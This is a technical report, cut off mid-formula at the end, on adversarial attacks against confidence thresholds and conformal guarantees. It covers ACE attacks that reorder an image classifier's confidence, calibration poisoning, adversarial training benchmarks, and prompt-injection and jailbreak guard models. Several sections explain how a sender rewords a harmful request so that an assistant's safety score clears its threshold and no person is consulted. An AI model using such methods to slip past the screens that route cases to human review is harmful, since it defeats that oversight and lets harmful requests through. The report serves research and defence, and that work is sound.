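# Adversarial attacks on confidence thresholds and conformal guarantees

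## How a confidence threshold is set and what its guarantee assumes

A confidence threshold is a cut-off on a number that a machine-learning system computes alongside its output. If the number is above the cut-off, the system acts on its output without help. Otherwise it abstains or defers, meaning it passes the case to a person or a stronger model. Operators usually choose the threshold using data that nobody has tampered with, and some methods, most notably conformal prediction, come with a proven error rate. The proofs assume that later inputs resemble the earlier data in a precise sense. An attacker has a strong incentive to send inputs that violate this assumption, especially ones where the output is wrong and the number is high.

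The example used throughout is an assistant that receives requests and can carry them out. For each request x, a classifier computes a confidence score κ(x), which estimates the probability that the request is safe. If κ(x) is at least the threshold θ, the assistant acts; otherwise, it asks a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) points out that a confidence score need not be a true probability, as long as it ranks inputs well, with misclassified inputs scoring low. The usual choice for a neural network is the largest output of its softmax layer, the last layer, which turns raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one.

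### Acceptance rate, selective risk and the curve between them

Let g(x) equal 1 when κ(x) ≥ θ and 0 otherwise, and let ℓ equal 1 when the system's judgment is wrong and 0 when it is right. For the assistant, ℓ = 1 means that a request it would treat as safe is in fact harmful. Two quantities then describe the threshold:

acceptance rate: φ(θ) = E(g(x))

selective risk: R(θ) = E(ℓ · g(x)) / φ(θ)

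A confidence threshold has two rates: the share of requests the assistant acts on, and the share of those requests that are harmful. Both are averages over the distribution the requests come from. The threshold and its two rates make up the operating point.

The literature on selective classification calls φ "coverage", which causes confusion because in conformal prediction "coverage" means the probability that a set of labels contains the true one. From here on, this report calls φ the "acceptance rate" and that probability "conformal coverage". A system that returned every possible label for every input would have perfect conformal coverage, but if it acted only on sets with a single label, its acceptance rate would be zero.

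*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of choosing the threshold θ. An operator can fix the acceptance rate and minimize the risk at that rate. To accept 80% of requests, for example, the operator scores a held-out sample and sets θ at the 20th percentile of the scores. Or the operator can cap the selective risk and accept as many requests as the cap allows. The cap is harder to enforce, because a threshold that meets it on a held-out sample may do so by chance.

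Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for the luck. It sorts the held-out examples by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds. At each candidate it counts the k errors among the m accepted examples and solves for the error rate b at which so few errors would turn up with only a small probability δ′:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ′

For instance, with no errors among 1,000 accepted examples and δ′ = 0.001, b is 0.69%. The search tries several thresholds, so each gets an equal share of the total failure probability δ that the operator will tolerate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv started with a network whose error rate was about 6.5% and set a target of 1% among accepted images, with δ = 0.001. With the resulting threshold, the network accepted 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of them.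 The theorem assumes that held-out and later examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

Moving θ through its whole range traces the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against acceptance rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, notes that rejecting inputs in random order produces a flat line at the overall error rate. That line is the natural baseline, and a useful score brings the curve below it as the threshold rises. In one curve from *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021), an image network misclassifies about 5% of CIFAR-10 images when it accepts all of them, and about 0.5% of the accepted images when it accepts only the most confident 80%.

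The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the mean selective risk over all acceptance rates, so lower is better. To compute it, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of cervical smear images, records the error rate among the most confident fraction c of the test predictions as c increases from 1/n to 1, then integrates by the trapezoidal rule. It does this separately for each of five train-and-test splits, because pooling them would mix confidence values from differently calibrated models and could change the area appreciably. A threshold such as θ = 0.9 likewise means little apart from the model and calibration that produced the scores.

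AURC also has a form that shows where an attacker would push. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, prove that

AURC = E(α(x) · ℓ), with α(x) = −ln(1 − G(x)),

where G(x) is the share of inputs whose score is no higher than that of x. (This α is a weight, unrelated to the error level α of conformal prediction below.) The reason is short. An error counts at every threshold low enough to accept it. At a threshold that rejects a share t of inputs, the accepted share is 1 − t, so the error counts with weight 1/(1 − t), and integrating that from 0 to G(x) gives the logarithm. An error at the 10th percentile of confidence has weight 0.11, one at the median 0.69, one at the 99th percentile 4.6. Lifting a single wrong answer from the 10th percentile to the 99th therefore makes it count more than forty times as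 much, though no label has changed and the system's overall accuracy is what it was. Galil and El-Yaniv built an attack on this principle, and at its strongest about 20% of an image network's most confident predictions were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also relay an objection by Traub and colleagues that selective risk covers only accepted predictions, so it doesn't fully show how many undetected errors a system makes across all requests. At an acceptance rate of 80% and a selective risk of 0.5%, the assistant acts wrongly on 0.4% of all requests. The error rate that conformal prediction bounds is also measured over all requests.

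### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. The version in common use is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the recipe:

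1. Train the model and freeze it. Set aside n labelled examples that it never saw, the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when label y fits input x badly. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for y. (This runs opposite to a confidence score, where high is good.)
3. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true label, and sort the results from s₁, the smallest, to sₙ.
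4. Choose an error level α and let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose the assistant's operator has 999 calibration requests and wants α = 1%. Then k = 990. Say the 990th smallest score is 0.85. The prediction set for a new request contains each of the labels "safe" and "harmful" to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15. A request with κ(x) = 0.97 gets the set {safe}, and the assistant acts. A request with κ(x) = 0.70 gets both labels, and the assistant asks a person. With two labels, then, the rule "act only on the set {safe}" is a confidence threshold again, at 0.85, this time with a theorem attached:

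P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The theorem holds for any model and any data distribution, though a bad model produces large sets, which here means asking the person many questions. The theorem does require exchangeability, meaning that the n calibration examples and the test example have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes the test point as having "no special status amongst the calibration data".

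The proof takes three steps (leaving ties aside). First, by construction, the true label is in the set exactly when the test example's score, computed with its true label, is at most sₖ. Second, the same frozen function produced all n + 1 scores, so the scores are exchangeable too, and the test score is equally likely to land at any of the n + 1 ranks. Hence

P(s_test ≤ sₖ) = k / (n + 1).

Third, k was (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, so this fraction is at least 1 − α. For the assistant, it is 990/1,000.

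The guarantee is marginal, which means it averages over both calibration sets and test inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates show that the conformal coverage for a particular calibration set follows a beta distribution around the target. With n = 999 and α = 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points, so an unlucky operator may have 98.5% coverage instead of 99% and not know it.

The other average is over inputs, and it is a bigger problem for a safety filter. Suppose one request in 200 is harmful. Prediction sets that never contained the label "harmful" would miss the true label only 0.5% of the time, which is within the 1% allowed. A variant of the method fixes this problem by calibrating each label separately, but it needs enough harmful examples to calibrate on.

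The selective risk is bounded by α/φ, not α, where φ is the acceptance rate. When the assistant acts on a harmful request, the set {safe} excludes the true label, which happens on at most a share α of all requests. Dividing by φ converts this to a share of accepted requests. With α = 1%, the bound is 1.25% at an acceptance rate of 80% and 10% at an acceptance rate of 10%.

### The step that fails

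Now suppose the sender chooses the test input. A harmful request in its plain wording gets κ(x) = 0.25. Its true label, "harmful", has probability 0.75 and so a nonconformity score of 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.85. The set contains both labels, so the assistant asks a person. The sender then rewords the request until κ(x) reaches 0.95. The true label's score rises to 0.95, which is above the threshold, so "harmful" drops out of the set and the assistant acts.

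The first and third steps of the proof still hold. The true label is in the set exactly when its score is at most sₖ, and k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α. The second step, P(s_test ≤ sₖ) = k/(n + 1), fails because it requires the rank of the test score to be random, and the sender searched for an input whose rank is above k. For the requests where that search succeeds, the probability that the set contains the true label is zero instead of 99%. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only makes the threshold more precise, and the score is already above it. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound fails for the same reason, because its binomial formula describes errors among random draws and the sender is not drawing at random.

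*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) describes this failure for images, in which the true label's score rises but the threshold does not change. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, conformal coverage fell from the intended 90% to about 30%.

Some extensions of conformal prediction handle data that are not exchangeable. For example, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) uses weighted quantiles, so that recent observations can count for more when the distribution drifts. This suits changes that recent data already reflect. But an attack can cause a large, abrupt shift in the distribution, which Gendler and colleagues consider extremely hard to estimate.

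### Threat models and certificates

Any guarantee against an attacker needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and which changes to an input the attacker may make. For images the standard choice is a norm ball. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, write it as

B(x) = { x̃ : ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ r },

all the inputs x̃ within distance r of the clean input x, where the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. With a small r the ball holds only changes that a person would hardly notice. Text has no equally natural ball. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), observes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that text is discrete and that an altered text has to respect meaning. The assistant's rewritten request may differ from the original in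 every word.

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture and the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its insides but may be able to send queries and see the answers. Gray-box cases fall in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. If the system has a threshold, an attacker who can read κ(x) after each attempt knows whether the last rewording helped, while one who sees only whether the assistant acted learns one bit per attempt. Both can still succeed. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence in place. NIST advises testing defences against strong adaptive attacks, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks but were then broken by stronger ones.

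Attacks can also happen at different stages. Evasion changes the test input, and poisoning changes the data that the system learns or calibrates from. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) treats conformal prediction as vulnerable to both. A little poisoning can be enough to move the assistant's threshold, q, which is the 990th smallest of 999 calibration scores. If an attacker replaces ten calibration examples with mislabelled ones whose scores are close to 1, those ten take ranks 990 to 999 and q rises to nearly 1. Almost every set then contains both labels, so the assistant asks a person about almost everything. If the attacker instead corrupts the highest-scoring examples so that they score low, q falls and more harmful requests get through.

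A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every change the threat model allows, whether or not anyone has yet found an attack that uses it. For prediction sets the property usually reads

P(true label is in the set for x̃, for every x̃ in B(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

Because "for every" is inside the probability, the certificate holds even if the attacker sees the clean input and the calibration set before choosing the change. But the clean input must still be exchangeable with the calibration data. Someone who writes a harmful request from scratch is not altering a random draw from ordinary traffic, so a certificate of this form does not obviously apply to them at any radius.

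Randomized smoothing, a common source of certificates, adds random noise to an input and averages the model's output over the noise. This average provably changes slowly as the input changes, so a limit on the size of the tampering also limits how far a score can move.

### What a little hostile traffic does to an operating point

Let the assistant's threshold accept 80% of benign traffic with a selective risk of 0.5%, much like the image network above. ("Benign" here means only that nobody built the request to fool the score; a few such requests are harmful all the same.) Now let a share p of the traffic be hostile, and suppose that the attackers are good enough for every hostile request to clear the threshold. The selective risk becomes

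R = ((1 − p)(0.8)(0.005) + p) / ((1 − p)(0.8) + p).

A worried operator might raise the threshold to a level at which the system accepts only 40% of benign requests and makes no errors on those it accepts. The attackers' requests could still score above it.

| Hostile share p | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Selective risk at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
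| 0.1% | 80.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 12.6% | 21.7% |

The selective risk doubles when only 0.4% of requests, or one in 250, are hostile. Above that share, the stricter threshold is worse than the lenient one because it rejects benign requests but still accepts the hostile ones. Risk then rises as coverage falls, so raising the threshold, the operator's usual remedy, does harm. The acceptance rate, which an operator can monitor without true labels, barely changes.

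Assuming that every hostile request gets through gives the worst case. If only a fraction *a* of them gets through, *ap* replaces *p* wherever *p* stands alone in the formula. When *p* and *a* are both 10%, the selective risk is 1.9% instead of 12.6%. A certificate can put an upper bound on *a* for the attackers its threat model describes.

It has no bearing on p, which operators rarely know. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. The researchers found 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 such cases. Most used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. The count excludes any adversarial pages that cleared the threshold.

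## Image classifiers that may abstain, under attack

In 2021 Galil and El-Yaniv introduced ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), which changes an image classifier's confidence score without changing the predicted label, whereas early attacks aimed to change the label. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) credit them with the first attack of this kind. ACE makes a network less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong, so a threshold on the score rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones.

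### How ACE reorders the scores

ACE takes an image x, its true label and a step size ε, the most by which any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1. It has four steps:

1. Find the slope of the confidence score κ with respect to each pixel value, for the label that the network predicts, and keep only the sign. The result, η, is +1 for a pixel value that raises κ when it grows and −1 for one that lowers κ.
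2. If the prediction is right, change the image to x̃ = x − ε·η, which lowers κ. If the prediction is wrong, change it to x̃ = x + ε·η, which raises κ.
3. Run the network on x̃. If it predicts the same label as before, stop and use x̃.
4. If the label has changed, halve ε and return to step 2. After 15 attempts, give up and leave the image as it was.

Very small steps are enough because their effects add up across the pixels. To a first approximation, κ moves by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 pixel values. If the average slope were 0.001, a step of ε = 0.001 would move κ by 0.15. An attack on the label usually needs a larger step, because the label doesn't change until the image crosses the decision boundary into another class. ACE keeps the predicted labels and changes only how the images rank by confidence, so the attacker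 gains each time a wrong answer moves above a right one.

Here is a made-up example. A two-class network has judged five images, and the operator accepts predictions with κ ≥ 0.70.

| Image | Prediction | κ before | κ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| B | right | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| C | right | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| D | wrong | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| E | wrong | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Before the attack, the threshold accepts A, B and C, which are all classified correctly. Afterwards it accepts D, E and A, and two of the three are wrong. Every image keeps its predicted label, so accuracy is still 60%. The acceptance rate also happens to be 60% both times. AURC, the mean selective risk over all acceptance rates, rises from 0.13 to 0.71. A much weaker attack that only raised D's confidence to 0.82 would still do some harm, because D would overtake C and clear the threshold, raising AURC to 0.20.

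Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that grants loans to the applicants its model most confidently expects to repay. An attacker who tried to ruin the lender by flipping predicted labels would lower the model's accuracy, which the lender may be monitoring. The flipped cases might also miss the confidence threshold, since a case just across the decision boundary gets low confidence. ACE leaves overall accuracy unchanged. A lender that tracked accuracy among approved loans alone would see it drop, but only after the borrowers had defaulted.

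### From a good ranking to a reversed one

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on pretrained networks, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the black-box tests, the attacker could get only predicted labels from the target network, so it took the slopes from ten ResNet50 networks. ResNet50 and the other networks named below are common image networks. With ε = 0.05, the AURC of a ResNet50 target rose from 69.9 to 456.6 (AURC is multiplied by 1,000 here and below), while its accuracy stayed at 76.01%. AURC was already 436.9 at ε = 0.005, which is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

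That case favoured the attacker because the ten stand-ins had the same architecture as the target. Against four other architectures, the same stand-ins raised AURC from between 67 and 90 to between 298 and 360.

An attacker with access to the target model's gradients does far more harm. In the white-box test on EfficientNetB0 with ε = 0.005, AURC rose from 69.1 to 553.3, although the halvings had reduced the average step to about 0.0026. According to the caption of the risk-coverage curve, a user who accepted only the 20% most confident predictions would find almost 100% of them wrong. But according to the paper's introduction, about 20% of the most confident predictions are wrong, which is the figure used in the previous section.

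The AURC itself shows that the caption is right. Suppose a network has error rate e and the attacker manages to rank every error above every right answer. Selective risk is then 100% at acceptance rates up to e, and e/c at any higher acceptance rate c, so

worst possible AURC = e + e · ln(1/e).

EfficientNetB0 misclassifies 22.33% of the images. At that error rate, the area under the risk-coverage curve can be at most 0.558, or 558 on the scale used here, which happens when every wrong prediction is ranked as more confident than every correct one. The measured area under attack was 553.3, or 99% of that maximum. The attack had almost completely reversed the confidence ranking, so a stricter threshold would have left the user with a higher share of errors among the accepted predictions.

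A larger step doesn't always make the attack stronger. For VGG16 in the black-box test, selective risk at acceptance rates above 60% was higher with a step of ε = 0.005 than with ε = 0.05. ACE computes the slopes only once, at the original image, and a long step can go beyond the region where they still give the right direction. Galil and El-Yaniv expect an attack that takes many short steps and recomputes the slopes after each one to be stronger.

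The attacks with the smallest steps are less practical because they assume the attacker can feed numbers directly to the network. A white-box attack with ε = 0.0005 raised EfficientNetB0's AURC to 291.5, but an ordinary image file stores brightness in increments of 0.0039, so saving the picture would erase most of the change.

ACE never changes a label, so the only wrong predictions it can get accepted are those the network already makes. At an acceptance rate φ, the selective risk therefore can't exceed e/φ, where e is the network's error rate. For EfficientNetB0 at 80% acceptance, this limit is 28%. An attack that also changes correct labels to wrong ones and raises the network's confidence in them isn't bound by this limit.

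### Other confidence scores

The largest softmax output is the simplest confidence score. Galil and El-Yaniv tried three more careful scores, which might be expected to hold up better under attack.

SelectiveNet, an architecture by Geifman and El-Yaniv, has a separate output that learns which inputs to accept at a chosen acceptance rate. Built on a VGG16 network, it accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images and misclassified 0.67% of those. After the ACE attack with ε = 0.005, the error rate on accepted images, at the same acceptance rate, was 7.72% when the attack used the gradients of the acceptance output and 8.29% when it ignored that output and used the softmax score.

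The second figure is close to the highest selective risk possible at this coverage. The network misclassifies 6.46% of all images, so if every error were among the accepted 77.8%, selective risk would be 8.30%. A user who accepted every image would have had a lower error rate.

A deep ensemble averages the softmax outputs of several separately trained networks. This helps against very small steps. In white-box tests with ε = 0.0005, AURC was 269 for a single ResNet50, 154.8 for an ensemble of five and 133.7 for an ensemble of ten. At ε = 0.005 most of the advantage was gone, with an AURC of 555.4 for the single network and 510.5 for the ensemble of ten. In black-box tests, an ensemble of five ResNet50s had an AURC of 381.0 when the attacker's stand-in models were also ResNet50s, and 290.8 when they had other architectures.

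Monte Carlo dropout runs a network many times, switching off a random part each time, and measures how spread out the averaged class probabilities are. Except at the smallest steps, the attacker again did best by attacking the softmax output with nothing switched off, instead of the score in use. Galil and El-Yaniv guess that attacking softmax gives more direct control over an image's distance from the decision boundary, which the other scores also depend on. In the black-box tests, running the network 30 times instead of 10 made no difference.

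| Target on ImageNet (AURC × 1,000) | No attack | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | White-box, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, softmax | 69.9 | 456.6 | 555.4 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 63.8 | 381.0 | 523.3 |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 89.7 | 317.8 | 624.8 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout, 30 runs | about 95 | 275.2 | 622.9 |
| EfficientNetB0, softmax | 69.1 | 300.9 | 553.3 |
| EfficientNetB0, trained with adversarial images | 73.4 | 295.5 | 569.9 |

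### What the attacker has to know

Step 2 of ACE depends on whether the prediction is right, so the attacker needs the true label of every image. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks. They suggest that the predictions of a second, accurate model could replace the true labels.

Some attackers don't need to know the correct answers. An attacker may be able to ruin the lender just by raising confidence in every approval and lowering it in every refusal. Someone who sends a harmful request to the assistant in the previous section has an even easier task, because they know the request is harmful and need to raise only one score.

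Ledda and colleagues formalize an attack that needs no labels and raises the probability of whatever class the network already predicts for each input. If an attacker did this to all traffic, confidence in right and wrong answers would rise together, and the ranking would suffer less than under ACE. But an attacker who controls only some inputs can raise confidence on those and leave it unchanged on everyone else's. They also describe a variant by Obadinma and colleagues that gives each input a random target confidence. It does less damage, but the scores look more natural and the attack is harder to notice.

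### Whether adversarial training protects the score

The standard defence against attacks that change the label is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer attacks the training images, within a set limit, then adjusts the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. This may not protect a confidence score, because a network can give the same label to every image near the original while its confidence in that label varies a great deal.

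Galil and El-Yaniv tested one such network, an EfficientNetB0 trained with a method called AdvProp, and concluded that the training gave no significant protection. The last row of the table above supports this for the larger steps, but the network did better than the ordinary one at smaller steps. At ε = 0.0005 in the white-box test, its AURC was 144.7, about half the ordinary network's 291.5. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that adversarial training focuses on changes large enough to cross the decision boundary, and suggest training against ACE itself. AdvProp is also a rather weak test of adversarial training as a defence, since its inventors used adversarial images to improve recognition of ordinary ones.

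Ledda and colleagues reached a more favourable view with a broader test of 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection. Their argument starts from a two-class problem in which an image has true probability z of belonging to class A. Ordinary training settles, ideally, on the output z. Now let an attacker be able to shift the output by β in either direction. Training against this attacker minimizes

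−z · ln(a − β) − (1 − z) · ln(1 − a − β)

over the output a, and setting the derivative to zero gives a = z − β(2z − 1). For z = 0.95 and β = 0.2 the output is 0.77 instead of 0.95. Adversarially trained networks should therefore be underconfident, and an attacker who wants high confidence has further to go.

The formula is correct for its idealized case, but low confidence alone doesn't protect against attacks, because an operator who finds that all scores are lower will choose a lower threshold. Protection depends on how far an attacker can move one score relative to the others, and Ledda and colleagues measured something close to this. Their confidence score is entropy, −Σ p·ln p over the class probabilities p, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. For each of 8,000 images, they drove the entropy as low and as high as they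 could and recorded the difference.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the average gap ran from 0.34 to 0.92 on a scale 2.30 long for the networks with reliable results. Another network had a gap of 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues distrust that result because the network's architecture hides the gradients their attack needs. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the gap was between 1.35 and 2.27 on a scale 6.91 long. So adversarial training limits these attacks but doesn't stop them. Accuracy under attack was a poor guide to which networks had stable scores. Of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, the one with the smallest reliable gap ranked 13th on accuracy, while the one with the largest gap ranked 8th.

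### A benchmark for robust classifiers that may abstain

An operator can't tell from a gap in entropy how many wrong answers will clear the threshold. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (July 2026) judged adversarial training by how many wrong answers get through in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They trained networks with six existing methods and one of their own, under matching conditions, on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. They used two architectures, four ways of varying the training images and three random seeds. They tested each network on clean images, on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, and on attacked images. The main attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring accuracy under attack, with changes of up to 8/255.

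Their main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. The generalized risk is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, or selective risk times acceptance rate, and AUGRC is its mean over all acceptance rates. A wrong prediction x counts from the acceptance rate at which it first clears the threshold up to 100%. If a share G(x) of inputs scores below it, that stretch has length G(x). With ℓ = 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one,

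AUGRC = E(ℓ · G(x)).

The corresponding formula for AURC uses −ln(1 − G(x)) instead of G(x), so an error at the 99th percentile of confidence has a weight of 0.99 in AUGRC and 4.6 in AURC. Sournac and colleagues prefer AUGRC partly because rare confident errors affect it less. This makes comparisons between training methods more stable, but an attacker is trying to produce exactly those errors.

AUGRC also splits into two parts. Take a random wrong prediction. On average half of the other wrong predictions score below it, and so does a share 1 − AUROC of the right ones. AUROC here is the probability that a random right prediction has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one: 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for a useless one. With error rate e, this gives

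AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC).

The first part comes from the classifier's errors and would remain even if they were ranked perfectly, while the second comes from ranking them badly.

Sournac and colleagues report that accuracy under attack and AUGRC are only weakly linked. Their example is IKL-AT, which penalizes differences between a network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. Averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images and over the four ways of varying the training images, its accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 68.1% for standard adversarial training. But its AUGRC was slightly worse, at 8.00 compared with 7.85 (AUGRC values are multiplied by 100 here and below).

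The methods that are hardest to fool can leave an operator worse off on clean images. With basic image variation, IKL-AT and standard adversarial training both classified about 85% of clean images correctly, but IKL-AT ranked its errors worse, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.87. Under AutoAttack, IKL-AT also ranked its errors worse, but it made fewer of them and had a lower (better) AUGRC, at 11.27 against 12.32.

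With selective risk held to 5% under AutoAttack, three of the strongest existing methods could accept only 26%, 23% and 18% of images. IKL-AT, which accepted 23%, classified about 55% of the attacked images correctly, so it had to reject more than half of its correct answers. Very few errors forced the threshold this high. The accepted errors were 5% of the 23%, or 1.15% of all images, which is about one in forty of the network's errors. These figures understate the problem because the threshold was fitted to the attacked images. An operator who set it on clean images before the attack would not have that advantage.

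### Training on evidence

Sournac and colleagues propose Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT), which changes the network's output to a non-negative amount of evidence for each class c. Adding one to this evidence gives α_c. Dividing each α_c by their sum S gives the class probabilities, while S grows with the total evidence. With three classes, α = (8, 1, 1) and α = (80, 10, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.8, but the total evidence is 7 in the first case and 97 in the second. The decision to accept uses only the entropy of the probabilities.

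One part of training rewards the right label on clean images and discourages unfounded evidence. The other searches for the permitted change to each image that moves the logarithms of the α_c furthest, and penalizes that movement. Penalizing movement in the logarithms makes sense because if no ln α_c moves by more than ρ, then no class probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), which is 1.22 for ρ = 0.1. Entropy then can't change much either, and an input well clear of the threshold stays on the same side of it. Training makes ρ small on the training images but doesn't guarantee that it is small on new ones, so this is not a certificate.

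On CIFAR-10 with the larger architecture, averaged over clean and attacked images, EV-AT reduced AUGRC to 6.52, from 7.68 for TRADES-AWP, the existing method with the best trade-off. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.8%. EV-AT took about a third less training time per pass through the data than TRADES-AWP, and each prediction requires a single run of the network. However, with the smaller architecture, standard adversarial training had a lower average AUGRC than EV-AT for two of the four ways of varying the images.

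The split of AUGRC shows that EV-AT beats standard adversarial training, the oldest method in the comparison, by making fewer errors rather than by ranking them better. With basic image variation, EV-AT had an AUROC of 0.86 on clean images and 0.97 under AutoAttack, while standard adversarial training had 0.87 and 0.97. EV-AT ranks errors better than TRADES-AWP, which had 0.81 and 0.94.

### Wrong answers and confident wrong answers

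The AUROC figures suggest that the score separates right predictions from wrong ones better under attack than on clean images, although Sournac and colleagues conclude that it no longer separates them under attack. For standard adversarial training with basic image variation, the formula for AUGRC implies an AUROC of about 0.87 on clean images and 0.97 under AutoAttack, and the paper's supplement reports the same values.

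| Standard adversarial training | Error rate | AUGRC × 100 | Part due to errors | Part due to ranking | AUROC implied | AUROC reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 14.9% | 2.79 | 1.11 | 1.68 | 0.867 | 0.868 |
| AutoAttack | 48.4% | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| PGD-20 | 45.3% | 15.81 | 10.28 | 5.53 | 0.777 | 0.777 |

Under AutoAttack, 95% of the AUGRC is due to the number of errors. This is compatible with one error in forty breaking the 5% limit, because AUROC averages over the whole ranking and is a poor measure of its top.

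The AUROC is probably high because AutoAttack succeeds whenever the predicted label is wrong, whatever the confidence. When all its attacks fail on an image, its public code returns that image unchanged. If Sournac and colleagues used this code unmodified, the correct predictions in their attacked set kept their clean confidence scores. Those images had also withstood every attack, and such images tend to have high confidence to begin with.

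The last row of the table comes from a simpler attack, projected gradient descent with 20 steps (PGD-20), which Sournac and colleagues ran as a check. It alters every image and keeps pushing down the probability of the true label for all 20 steps. PGD-20 fooled the network less often than AutoAttack, which makes it the weaker attack by the usual measure, but it did more harm to a classifier that may abstain. AUROC fell to 0.78 and AUGRC was higher. It is unclear how much of this harm comes from confident errors, because PGD-20 also lowers the scores of the correct predictions it fails to overturn. EV-AT showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.97 under AutoAttack and 0.79 under PGD-20, though it kept its lead in AUGRC.

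AutoAttack therefore understates what an attacker could do by targeting the score. By the formula, AUGRC at an error rate of 48.4% ranges from 11.7 if the ranking is perfect to 36.7 if it is fully reversed. The reported 12.32 is near the bottom of that range. ACE came within 1% of a full reversal on EfficientNetB0, but the entropy gaps suggest that stronger adversarial training should limit how far an attacker can reorder the ranking.

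Ledda and colleagues attacked the confidence scores of six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They mixed 8,000 ordinary images with 800 from classes the networks had never seen, for which any accepted prediction must be wrong, and raised the network's confidence on the 800. With changes of up to 8/255, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 for five of the networks. For the sixth it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so an image from an unknown class usually got a higher confidence score than one from a familiar class. That network classifies 64% of attacked images correctly, more than several of the others in the 15-network comparison.

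Sournac and colleagues did not test EV-AT against this kind of attack. In one experiment, they trained with an ordinary attack on the label instead of a search for the largest change in evidence, and AUGRC improved slightly, from 6.67 to 6.38. But they measured that under AutoAttack too, so the result doesn't show which version would better resist an attacker who raises the score. A test for that attacker would fix the threshold on clean images, search within the permitted changes for the wrong label with the highest confidence, and count the errors that pass the threshold.

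## Prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors with a threshold fixed on ordinary text

A guard model is a classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs, mainly for jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does something it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in text the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it instead of doing its task. The guard gives each text an attack probability p, and the system blocks the text if p is at or above a threshold t. Otherwise, it lets the text through. The confidence score for accepting a text is therefore 1 − p.

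Some guards are small classifiers built only for this task. Others are language models that output "safe" or "unsafe", and p comes from the probabilities they assign to those two words.

### A threshold set from a false-alarm budget

Operators have plenty of harmless text and few examples of the attacks they will face, so they usually set t on harmless text alone. In the notation used here, the rule that Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write down is

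t = the (1 − α) quantile of p(x) over a set C of benign texts,

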